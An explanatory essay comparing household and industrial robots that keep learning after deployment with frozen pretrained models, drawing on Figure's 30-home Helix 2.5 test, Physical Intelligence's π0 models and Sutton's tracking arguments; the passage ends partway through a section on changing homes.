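# Robots that keep learning after deployment, compared with robots pretrained for every case

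## What a robot can learn after it leaves the factory

For most of the industry's history, programmers specified a robot's movements. An arm on a car line, for example, welds the same joint thousands of times at a position that someone typed in. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to Market Business News. Most of them still follow a script or a remote human operator, as Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI.

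Some newer robots learn their movements through machine learning, in which engineers train a program on many examples of a task. The manufacturer can finish this training before the sale and ship a robot meant to cope with any home, farm or warehouse, or it can let the robot keep learning about the place where it works.

### How a robot learns at all

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. It takes in camera images, joint positions and perhaps a spoken instruction, and outputs motor commands many times a second.

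The policy contains a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the output the engineers wanted, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the engineers stop training, and from then on the weights determine how the robot behaves.

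The examples a robot learns from often come from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of test tasks for humanoid robots describes how somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot tries something, a program scores the result (say, 1 if the drawer opened and 0 if it did not), and training makes the movements that scored well more likely. It can find solutions that nobody demonstrated, but it takes a great many attempts, and a physical robot makes them slowly and breaks things. Engineers therefore run much of the training in simulation, where thousands of attempts take seconds. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that a routine perfected in simulation fails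 when an unexpected kerb or a small child gets in the way, which Nvidia's Jim Fan calls the "blind gymnast" problem.

Pretraining trains a robot's model on broad data from many places before the robot ships. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, narrower set of data, such as recordings of one task. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their makers start with a model trained on images and text and train it further to output movements. According to Anthropic, the resulting model maps camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm.

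The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with models trained on one task each, over 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. Pretrained robots still need fine-tuning for harder jobs. The robotics company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of extra data for most of a series of difficult household challenges, which included turning a key in a lock, and its robots then succeeded about 52% of the time.

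### Four things that can change, and one awkward drawer

A home robot that has learned from thousands of ordinary drawers might encounter a drawer with a worn runner, which opens only if someone lifts the front a centimetre before pulling. The robot grips the handle and pulls, and the drawer jams. The owner then shows it how to lift and pull. The robot might learn from this in one of four ways, ordered from the smallest change to the largest: storing a fact, storing a recording that a fixed model takes as input, training an adapter, or updating all its weights.

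A robot can learn a fact by storing a line of text in its memory, such as "drawer left of the stove: lift, then pull." Owners of NEO, a home humanoid from the Californian company 1X, will be able to add similar facts by marking rooms as "no go" zones, according to The Robot Report. Anyone can easily read and delete such an entry. Its effects, including unwelcome ones, are also easy to trace. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on NEO, notes that if an owner bars the robot from the bathroom for privacy, the robot will never clean it.

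However, the note can change what the robot does only if the policy accepts "lift the front, then pull" as an instruction, or if a separate language model reads the note and directs the policy step by step. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a VLA in this way. The combined system did worse than the VLA alone, but the strongest supervisors brought a net gain on tasks the VLA could not do alone. The jammed drawer is such a task, so there is some mild reason to think the note could help. It probably won't help if nothing in the robot's training resembles lifting a drawer by its handle.

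**Past experience as input.** After a robot opens a drawer successfully, it keeps a recording of the camera images and the path of its hand. The next time it faces the drawer, its software finds the recording and feeds it to the policy alongside the live picture. The policy's weights stay as they were when the robot shipped. Pasting a worked example into a chatbot's prompt works the same way. The method only helps if the policy was trained to use such examples. An owner can watch the recording but can't tell from it whether the policy has copied the lift, the slow speed or the angle of the wrist. Deleting the recording removes its effect completely.

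**An adapter.** This is a small set of added weights that engineers train while the large model stays fixed. Suppose, with sizes chosen for illustration, that one layer of the network is a table W of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million numbers. A common design leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables, B (4,000 by 8) and A (8 by 4,000), so that the layer computes with

W + BA

in place of W. Training adjusts only B and A, which hold 64,000 numbers between them, 0.4% of the original count. A batch of recorded openings could be enough to teach the lift this way, even if the policy had never performed it.

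Nobody can tell from those 64,000 numbers that the robot has learned to lift the drawer, so engineers can check the change only by testing the robot. They can easily undo it by switching the adapter off, which leaves W exactly as it was. While the adapter is on, however, BA acts on everything that passes through the layer, so the robot may start lifting the good drawers as well. Engineers can avoid this by loading the adapter only when the robot faces the bad drawer, but then the robot again needs a stored fact about where that drawer is.

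Retraining all of a robot's weights leaves the most room for improvement. With enough varied examples, the robot might learn something general, such as to lift a drawer that jams halfway. But retraining also puts every existing skill at risk, because a network trained on new tasks can lose old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Comparing the old and new weights shows billions of tiny differences but doesn't reveal what the robot learned or forgot, so someone must test it on its old skills as well as the new one. Undoing the drawer lesson requires a copy of the weights saved beforehand, and restoring that copy also erases every lesson learned since.

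A written note is the most efficient way to teach a robot about one odd drawer, provided the robot can already make the movement. If it can't, a recording may help a policy built to use one. Failing that, someone has to train the weights. Much of the disagreement over learning after sale is about how often a robot in a new home or warehouse lacks a fact and how often it lacks a skill.

### On the robot or on a server

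Running a policy takes much less computing than training it, and a robot can do it on board. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes an Nvidia computer inside every NEO that handles perception and decisions without heavy use of the cloud. Training needs much more memory. For example, a policy with 3 billion weights at two bytes each needs 6 gigabytes to run. Common training methods also store a correction and some running averages for every weight, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 48 gigabytes before any working space. A robot can easily store notes and recordings, and it may manage to train an adapter overnight. Full retraining usually happens on a central server, which receives the robot's recordings and sends back new weights.

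Training on a server can change one robot or a whole fleet. The server could train an adapter on recordings from one kitchen and send it back to that kitchen alone. This is on-site learning even though the computing happens elsewhere, because the robot's behaviour changes lastingly as a result of its own place of work. In fleet learning, the company mixes recordings from thousands of kitchens, trains one shared model and sends it to every robot.

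Companies that describe their robots as learning often blur the difference between remembering a preference and updating the model's weights. 1X advertises that NEO "learns and unlocks new capabilities" with continued use, which could mean either. For a chore that NEO cannot do, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely, and Smartmania reports that each session improves the base model that all NEOs share. An employee wearing a headset would therefore guide NEO through opening the awkward drawer the first time. NEO would open it without help after some later update, if the recording from that one kitchen influences the training enough among all the others.

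Factory robots learn in similar ways. According to Inc. Russia, Agility Robotics chief executive Peggy Johnson said the American maker of two-legged warehouse robots can add skills to its new Digit 5 by remote update and uses data from working robots for further training. The Swiss firm Embodied AI (2026) does more of the teaching on site. The company says in a press release that its robot AIR starts each job under a human operator, learns from the recorded runs until it can work alone, "typically within a month", and passes what it has learned to the next robot. AIR is still being tested with manufacturers.

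### Where such robots stand in late 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain sorted 14 tasks into five levels, using the then publicly available evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places and objects.

| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
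| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or scope | Food delivery; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities shown, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Single skills shown under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
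| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Eleven of the 14 tasks mainly involve handling objects, and only one of those, warehouse picking, had reached production. Amazon's Vulcan arm stows and picks goods from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Rivière and Denain put reliability in such deployments above 99%, based on interviews with roboticists, not published measurements. The setting contributes a good deal to this reliability. Vulcan operates in a zone without people and calls for human help with the rare item it cannot handle, and an employee has to bring Stretch to its container.

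The contents of a home change constantly, and as Rivière and Denain remark, nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans. They therefore consider handling unfamiliar objects and layouts the main bottleneck for household robots, and they found that robots had largely not demonstrated this ability outside laundry and tidying. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, has since reported that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.

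1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, before the robot had all its planned abilities. Pre-orders opened in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month, and 1X says customers reserved 10,000 robots, a year's production, within five days. In April 2026, 1X wrote that the robots leaving its factory were going first to its own staff for testing in their homes, and repeated its promise to deliver to the first customers in 2026. No reliable report of a delivery to a paying customer had appeared by early December. Customers can expect what 1X calls "basic autonomy", and NEO will not be allowed to cook at first.

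In China, PrimeBOT began delivering its first personal robots to buyers on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and announced its 10,000th unit the following month, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. These are the company's own figures, and a production count doesn't show what chores a robot can do. Hindustan Times reports that, across the market, the research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

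San Franciscans can also have a humanoid clean their homes. In July, the start-up Tau Robotics offered this to selected applicants for $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). The service relaunched at the end of October, and TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* described it as free and by invitation only, with eight robots that had worked about 160 hours over nearly 100 cleanings. Human operators steer the robots in real time through the robots' cameras, with some help from AI. Even with human operators, the two robots that a MarketWatch reporter tried in October were good at vacuuming and mopping but poor at loading a dishwasher, according to Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*. Tau records every visit in full, and customers cannot switch the cameras off. The company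 uses the footage to train models that it hopes will one day do the work without an operator.

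## The case for shipping a robot that already copes with new places

When Tau's robots clean an unfamiliar flat, a human operator makes up for what their model can't do. Some companies want the model to be able to handle unfamiliar places before the robot is sold. They would ship a frozen model, whose weights do not change between official releases, and expect it to work zero-shot, meaning in places or with objects that were not in its training data.

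Supporters of this approach mainly argue that a model trained on enough different homes learns what homes have in common and can use it in the next one. They add that owners do not want to train a machine, and that a manufacturer can test a frozen model once for all its customers. Much of the industry already accepts a weaker version of the main claim. According to Epoch AI, companies that build their models in different ways all bet that broad pretraining produces better robots than training from scratch on each task. That bet does not imply that a robot needs no more training once it arrives.

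### Why variety should help

Suppose engineers train a policy in a single kitchen, where the cutlery drawer is always to the left of a red kettle. The policy can learn to open the drawer by moving the hand to a spot left of the kettle, because this works throughout the training data. The shortcut fails in a kitchen where the kettle is somewhere else. In recordings from a hundred kitchens, the kettle's position no longer predicts where the hand should go, but the handle's position still does. Training reduces the error across all the recordings, so the policy learns to use the handle instead.

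*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) builds on earlier research that treats a robot's success in new places as a function of the number of environments (M), objects (N), and demonstrations of each object in each environment (K), which makes M × N × K recordings. A hypothetical laboratory making 10,000 recordings could record ten objects 1,000 times each in one kitchen, or ten times each in every one of 100 kitchens. If training in varied kitchens helps a robot learn what kitchens have in common, the robot trained in 100 kitchens should do better in a kitchen that is new to both robots.

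In April 2025, Physical Intelligence varied the number of training environments for π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model for robots with arms on a moving base. Its engineers put the robots in homes absent from the training data and asked them to put away dishes, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports that performance rose steadily with the number of training environments. After about 100, π0.5 came close to matching a comparison model that had also been trained on data from the test homes.

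This is probably the most direct evidence for shipping a finished model, because the comparison model had the data that on-site learning would supply and gained little from it. Both models still made mistakes, so unfamiliarity with the home can't have been their main limitation. However, Physical Intelligence built π0.5 to cope with new settings and did not aim for new skills or great dexterity, so the result may not apply to chores that require more dexterity.

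Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots of the kind in the test. The rest included recordings from stationary robots in many other homes and from other types of robot, as well as images and text from the web. Physical Intelligence trained further versions, each leaving out one source, to find out what each source contributed.

| Data left out | Success on cleaning tasks | Success with unfamiliar objects |
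|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference to ordinary cleaning, but without it the robot was worse at putting a named, unfamiliar object into a drawer. Physical Intelligence says this is because web images had taught the model to recognize many more kinds of object. The data from other homes mattered most in both columns. Without them, the robot did what the prompt asked in only 33% of the trials with unfamiliar objects and succeeded in 31%, so most failures seem to have come from going for the wrong object rather than fumbling the right one.

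The percentages in the table are averages over parts of a task, such as the share of objects that ended up in the right place. A robot that clears nine of ten dishes scores 90%, but it would fail a stricter test that required all ten.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran such a test in September 2026 with its model Helix 2.5. To get varied training data, Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores or working and to upload the videos through an app. *Introducing Index*, Figure's announcement of the resulting dataset, reports 116 environments, 373 tasks and 1,146 handled objects in every 1,000 hours. Software discards any clip that too closely resembles an earlier one. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that by October, more than 90,000 people were contributing each week and adding about 35 minutes of experience every second.

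Figure's engineers pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index alone, starting from random weights. They then fine-tuned it separately for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, using recordings of those chores that included neither the test homes nor the toys, towels and bedding in them. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the model's predecessor unloading and reloading a dishwasher without help, a four-minute task that took it across a full-sized kitchen. But Helix 02 depended on data from the places where it would later work.

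Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

- For the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- It had to fold each towel so that the four corners met to within about an inch, in at most three minutes.
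- To make the bed, it had to bring the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth the fabric, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

For each task, Figure used one fixed checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, in all 30 homes. Figure gave no partial credit, so a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

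For comparison, the engineers trained a second set of policies with the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but without Index. The counts come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean account of Figure's write-up.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
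| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Park points out that Figure's text gives 9% for the model without Index, while the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. The difference hardly matters compared with the increase to 56% with Index. Since only the pretraining differed, the increase is good evidence that recordings of people can prepare a robot for homes it has never entered.

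Index may have had a lot of practice at the three chores, even though Figure says none of them makes up more than 1.90% of the dataset. When Figure announced Index, people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours, twice what π0.5 had from its own kind of robot. The test is therefore better evidence about new homes than about chores that are rare in the training data.

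Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had learned one of the chores from data collected at the test site. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, none of it from the test homes. But the two models also had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-site data. A cleaner experiment would have given Helix 2.5 a few hours of data from each home and measured the gain. Physical Intelligence made that kind of comparison with π0.5, but Figure's reported results don't include one.

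Figure expects further gains from more data. Its engineers trained four models on growing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and measured how far each model's predicted movements were from recorded ones. The error fell predictably with each doubling of the data, and the engineers used the smaller runs alone to forecast the error on the largest portion almost exactly. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but the experiment measured errors in predicted movements rather than whether robots succeeded in making beds, and we can't tell from it how many more doublings it would take to get from 56% to 99%.

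All these numbers come from Figure and have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Adcock released about four hours of video, which could hold all 420 trials only if they averaged 34 seconds each, so viewers can watch much of the work but can't check the count. Academic groups study the same question on a smaller scale. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) compares robots trained in three, five or ten environments and tests them in four new ones. Few such groups could rent 30 homes, let alone collect a dataset like Index.

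### What came after π0.5

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. Earlier models in the series received a short instruction with each recording, such as "clean the kitchen". In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe adding notes on how fast and how well the robot had worked and whether it had made a mistake, along with pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later. These labels let the model learn from clumsy or failed attempts without copying them, because engineers can ask for fast, high-quality work when the robot is in use. This greatly increases the amount of usable data.

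Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. It also makes espresso and folds laundry about as well as earlier models that Physical Intelligence trained specifically for each job. An industrial two-armed robot folded T-shirts with 80% success although nobody had collected folding data on that robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

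Physical Intelligence's showpiece was a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when a person guided it. The company found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its own data, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder found that the public footage shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is close to the supposedly new task. The company concedes that with so much training data, it is hard to be certain which tasks are new. Exame adds that robotics has no widely accepted benchmark that outsiders could use to check.

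Even so, the robot could already make the movements before the jump from 5% to 95%. It lacked the instructions, which an owner or a note in the robot's memory could supply without changing the model's weights. The frozen model would then work in many more homes, but somebody on site would have to explain unfamiliar appliances such as the air fryer.

Physical Intelligence's business customers still usually train its models on their own jobs. In October 2026 the company opened a test version of a service that lets other firms use its latest models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual routine: a firm records demonstrations of its job, fine-tunes the model on them, tries it on the robot and uses the failures to choose what to record next. One robot maker did this for four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of small parts. The company says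 pretraining shortens this work considerably, but it hasn't eliminated it. However, a factory wants one job done almost perfectly, while a household might accept a robot that does many jobs adequately.

### Practice in copies of real places

A robot that learns only by imitating recordings of people sees few examples of its own mistakes, so a small slip can take it into a situation that none of the recordings cover. More recordings may not fix this. Laboratories commonly use a method called DAgger, in which a person corrects the robot where it goes wrong, and engineers add the corrections to the training data and train it again. This can make a robot reliable at a task, but it takes human labour each time.

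In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder calls doing this for every new task "prima facie untenable". Vedder, who also co-wrote the π0.7 paper, expects robots to follow the path of language models. Developers first trained language models to imitate ever more text, then chose the text more carefully, and now use most of their computing for reinforcement learning. In Vedder's view, this last stage largely stopped language models from guessing confidently, because a model that asserts something false and can't recover from it scores badly.

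He thinks robotics is still somewhere between the first two stages. It has no equivalent of the internet to learn from, so companies have to make their own data. In the missing stage, he expects engineers to build simulations from real places, let a pretrained policy practise in them by reinforcement learning, and move the improved policy back to real robots. Imitation would give the robot a reasonable first attempt at a drawer, and thousands of simulated failures would teach it to recover when the drawer jams, without anyone having to stand in the kitchen and correct it.

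The plan depends on how faithfully the simulation copies the place. A camera scan can capture a drawer's position and size, but not that its runner is worn. If the simulated drawer slides freely, the robot gets no practice at lifting one that sticks. Engineers could vary the friction at random so that the robot meets some stiff drawers, and this would probably help with faults they had thought to include.

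Vedder's argument is a forecast, made with a "high degree of confidence". Some of the relevant experiments are under way. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to further train general-purpose policies in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated scenes, and tests them on scenes and objects not used in that training. This measures transfer between simulated rooms, but the move to a real room is the harder part of Vedder's plan.

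Practice in simulation is part of pretraining if engineers build the simulations from a thousand other people's kitchens, and the customer then receives a finished robot. But if they scan the customer's own kitchen and train a policy for it, the robot has learned on site.

### What owners and testers are spared

Teaching a household robot takes up time that people bought it to save. The 华尔街见闻 article *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes the usual cycle, in which a robot collects data in a place, engineers train it, and it goes back to work there. For robots in ordinary houses, that could make every household a separate training project. If each chore took five hours of demonstrations per home, to use an invented number, ten chores in 10,000 homes would take 500,000 hours, or 250 working years of 2,000 hours each. Owners would also be untrained teachers. One might show the robot a drawer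 ten times in the same evening light, not knowing that it also needs to see the drawer in the morning.

Pretraining is expensive too, but the cost doesn't grow with each customer. Figure committed to spending over $1 billion on data and computing within 12 months. That would be $100,000 per robot if spread over 10,000 robots, five times the price of a NEO, but only $1,000 if spread over a million. The economic case for pretraining is therefore strong for a company that expects to sell a great many robots, and weak for a maker of a few hundred specialised farm machines.

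Robots that share a frozen model are also easier to test. If 10,000 robots have the same hardware and weights, what a tester learns about one of them largely holds for the rest. If each robot has trained on its own home, there are 10,000 different policies, and a tester who passes one knows much less about the others. A convincing test may take many trials, but the manufacturer only has to run them once for a frozen model. When a customer reports a fault, engineers can also load the identical model in the laboratory and try to reproduce it. The drawback is that any flaw the testers miss reaches every home at once.

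A robot with a frozen model still needs new tests with each release. The original Helix controlled a humanoid's upper body, and Helix 02 extended this to the whole robot. For Helix 2.5, Figure dropped the pretrained image-and-text model it had used for Helix 02 and started again from random weights. A tester who had approved Helix 02 for loading dishwashers could not assume that Helix 2.5 would do it equally well, or fail in the same ways. Physical Intelligence says it can update the models behind its service "rapidly". A robot with a frozen model might therefore behave differently from one day to the next, even if nothing in the owner's house has changed.

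The releases will probably keep coming, because a frozen model can't learn a new skill without one. Helix 2.5 could do a chore it knew in a new home, but engineers had to train it for each chore first. An owner who wants the robot to iron has to wait until the company collects ironing data and ships new weights. Figure is preparing for a lot more training. Fox reports that the company has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing infrastructure, with access to up to 100,000 Nvidia processors and deployment starting in the second half of 2027.

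### A daily chore at 56%

At the rate in Figure's test, a robot that makes the bed every morning would fail on about ten mornings a month. If it also had to fold the towels and tidy the toys, it would finish all three chores on about one day in six, assuming success at one did not affect the others. Someone would have to check its work every day. Figure's robot is also slow. In one demonstration, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

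The strict scoring makes the robot look less capable than it is. To clear 14 toys in 40% of trials, assuming that each toy is an independent attempt with the same chance p of success, it needs

p¹⁴ = 0.40, so p ≈ 0.94.

The robot fails on about one toy in 16, which is impressive in an unfamiliar living room. But to clear the whole room 99% of the time, roughly the reliability that Rivière and Denain found in warehouse picking, it could fail on only about one toy in 1,400. Tidying may not need that standard, since a family might happily pick up one toy left under the sofa, but carrying a hot pan clearly does.

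The 56% figure also doesn't distinguish a crooked duvet from a case where somebody had to stop the robot for safety. Both count as failures, but an owner could live with only the first. Gulf News points out that a product in daily use would also have to be safe around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News.

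The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across homes. A robot could average 56% by succeeding slightly more than half the time in every home, or by nearly always succeeding in 17 of the 30 homes and nearly always failing in the other 13, perhaps because the beds there are too close to the wall. In those 13 homes, a second attempt would seldom help, and a frozen model would keep failing at the same beds until the next release.

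## The case for robots that learn the place where they work

A robot that fails to make the same bed every morning could in principle learn from its failures. Supporters of on-site learning want it to do this in the customer's home or warehouse, without waiting for the next release. Few of them want to skip pretraining. *LIBERO*, a paper that introduces 130 tasks for testing lifelong robot learning, predicts that factories will pretrain robots with a diverse set of skills, and calls it "a must" that the robots then keep learning with their users.

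Jun Jin, an assistant professor at the University of Alberta, made a bolder case in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, a talk at the UpperBound conference in Edmonton in May 2026. He later posted an edited transcript under the name jimchris. He summarizes his position as "Pretraining gives priors. Experience gives growth." Priors here are what the robot expects before it has seen the place. The title overstates the claim a little. Jin means that nobody can fully specify a general-purpose robot's abilities offline, "once and for all". A company that ships frozen models and plans a new release every few months could agree with that, but it would dispute that the growth has to come from each robot's own work.

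Supporters of robots that learn the place where they work give three main reasons: some facts are true of only one place, the world is too large for any robot to store, and places change after the robot arrives.

### Facts that no other home can teach

Two kitchens can look identical when the cupboards are shut, even if one family keeps its mugs beside the sink and the other keeps them above the fridge. A policy without memory receives the same picture and instruction in both kitchens, so it reaches for the same cupboard and is wrong in at least one of them. Training on recordings from another million homes wouldn't help, because the picture doesn't show where each family keeps its mugs.

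A robot that can't remember where the mugs are can still search for them. In a made-up kitchen with eight cupboards, where the mugs are equally likely to be in any of them, it will open 4.5 on average to find them. If it fetches ten mugs a day, it will open 35 more cupboards than necessary every day for as long as the family owns it, whereas a robot with a memory has to search only once.

A robot can't learn by searching what each person is allowed to do. Nothing about the study door shows that the lodger may not go in, so somebody has to tell the robot, and the robot has to remember it. Personal taste is similar. In *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*, an essay for a robotics group at MIT, Mendez Mendez (2023) imagines one home robot learning to make coffee and passing the skill to his own robot. He would still want his coffee made the way he likes it, with his own appliances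 and ingredients.

This argument is the hardest of the three to dispute, but it also requires the least change to the robot. The robot can record what it learns in a line of text, such as "mugs: above the fridge", without changing its weights. A manufacturer can therefore accept the whole argument and still ship a frozen model, as long as the robot can save notes. Jin himself counts maps and written notes as memory outside the network.

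Notes go out of date when the family reorganizes the kitchen, and a robot with thousands of them has to find the right one. Jin suggests keeping a note only if the future mistakes it should prevent outweigh the burden of storing it. A note that bars the lodger from the study is useless to a robot that can't tell the lodger from the owner. Instructions given to a fixed model also don't build on each other, as Mendez Mendez complained of prompting in general, so a hundred notes about cupboards don't make a robot any better at opening them.

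### A world larger than the robot

The second argument comes from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) lists an early talk on it by Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta. In 2024 the two proposed the "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many decision-making problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations. Javed and Sutton think it will do better if it keeps adjusting them to its current surroundings.

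*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Javed and Sutton's argument that a bigger network would never let an agent catch up with the world, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. The paper contrasts this view with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that large models converge on a shared picture of reality as they grow. If that hypothesis is right, a robot with enough varied training should work in a new place without further learning, whereas if Javed and Sutton are right, it will always have to choose what to remember and what to forget.

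*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models mathematically how a decision-maker with limited memory learns as the world grows more complex. The decision-maker has to learn which of N possible states the world is in, and its memory may grow with N. The world counts as small if memory grows faster than N, and big otherwise. In a big world, the decision-maker ends up ignoring almost all of the states, however it updates its memory. Its loss is then at least as large as the probability that the true state is one it ignores.

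How much this matters for robots depends on how that probability is spread across states. In the study's most pessimistic result, performance gets worse as the world grows, even though memory grows too. That result assumes that no tiny fraction of the states accounts for much of the probability, which may not be true of drawers. If a few hundred kinds of drawer make up nearly all the drawers in the world, a robot can ignore the rest with little loss in performance.

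The number of possible situations can also be a poor measure of how much a robot has to learn. A home with 200 movable objects, each in any of ten places, has 10²⁰⁰ possible arrangements, far more than any network could list, but the robot picks up a mug in much the same way in nearly all of them. The hypothesis is a problem for a pretrained robot only where the right movement depends on details that its training didn't cover.

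### Following the present in a world that never changes

A learner that converges settles on one best answer, while a learner that tracks keeps adjusting to whatever it has met most recently. Tracking is useful when the world changes, but Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that it can also outperform converging when the world stays the same. They demonstrated this with a small example called the Black and White problem, and then with the board game Go.

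A corridor shows the principle, again with invented numbers. The ceiling has 50 white tiles, then 50 black ones, then 50 white ones, and so on. A very simple robot rolls along and has to predict the colour of the next tile. It can't tell where in the corridor it is, and it can store only one number, p, its estimate of the chance that the next tile is white. After each tile it updates p by

p ← p + α(x − p),

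where x is 1 for a white tile and 0 for a black one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the latest tile counts.

Half the tiles are white, so the best fixed value of p is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every tile. A robot with α = 1 predicts the colour it has just seen. It is wrong only where the colour changes, once in 50 tiles, so its average squared error is 0.02, less than a tenth of that of the robot with fixed p. It does better even though the ceiling stays the same, because the part of the corridor it is in now helps predict the part it is about to enter.

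In her master's thesis, *Investigating Experience*, Koop (2008) calls this property temporal coherence, meaning that what an agent senses tends to stay consistent over short periods. Without it, tracking increases error. If somebody shuffled the tiles, the robot with α = 1 would be wrong half the time, for an average error of 0.5, twice that of the fixed prediction. What a robot senses while working in one kitchen all day is highly coherent, so the robot can benefit from tracking.

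Go also has this property, since each move adds a single stone and the next position looks much like the last. Koop reports that a Go program with a memory that adapted to recent experience improved "dramatically" on the best static solution. Sutton and colleagues also let a learner tune its own step size, the α in the corridor example. This had a large long-term effect on the Black and White problem but made little difference on a comparable problem where the learner could converge.

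However, tracking helps the corridor robot only because it cannot store the pattern and count tiles. If it could, a fixed rule would predict every tile. A modern VLA, by contrast, has billions of weights and can see which kitchen it is in. Go also shows how much greater capacity can achieve. In 2016 AlphaGo, built by a DeepMind team that Silver led, beat the champion Lee Sedol with networks whose weights stayed fixed during play. But it also searched ahead from the current board position, which is another way of concentrating on the present.

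The 2007 result has a second weakness as a case for retraining robots on site. The rule "predict the colour you saw last" never changes, so a frozen policy can follow it if its input includes what the robot saw a moment ago. Tracking therefore requires some memory of recent events, but it requires new weights only when the thing to be tracked is too complicated for the policy to pick up from its input.

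The result shows that adapting can help a limited learner, but not how much it would help a strong pretrained robot. Physical Intelligence's comparison, in which π0.5 performed nearly as well as a model that had trained on the test homes, suggests that the benefit may be small for simple tidying. There is little evidence of larger gains, or about harder jobs, partly because researchers lack a good test environment. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar (2024) proposes that such an environment should meet two criteria. It should capture the complexity of continual learning in practice and still allow quick, small-scale experiments.

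### Homes, owners and motors change

Pretraining relies on the future resembling the training data. Mendez Mendez points out that households change. People buy new appliances, move the furniture, remodel, change their minds about what they want and take the robot to a new home. The robot changes too, as its motors wear out or somebody upgrades a sensor. He adds that even if nothing changed, a pretrained model would make mistakes, which a robot that receives feedback every day could correct.

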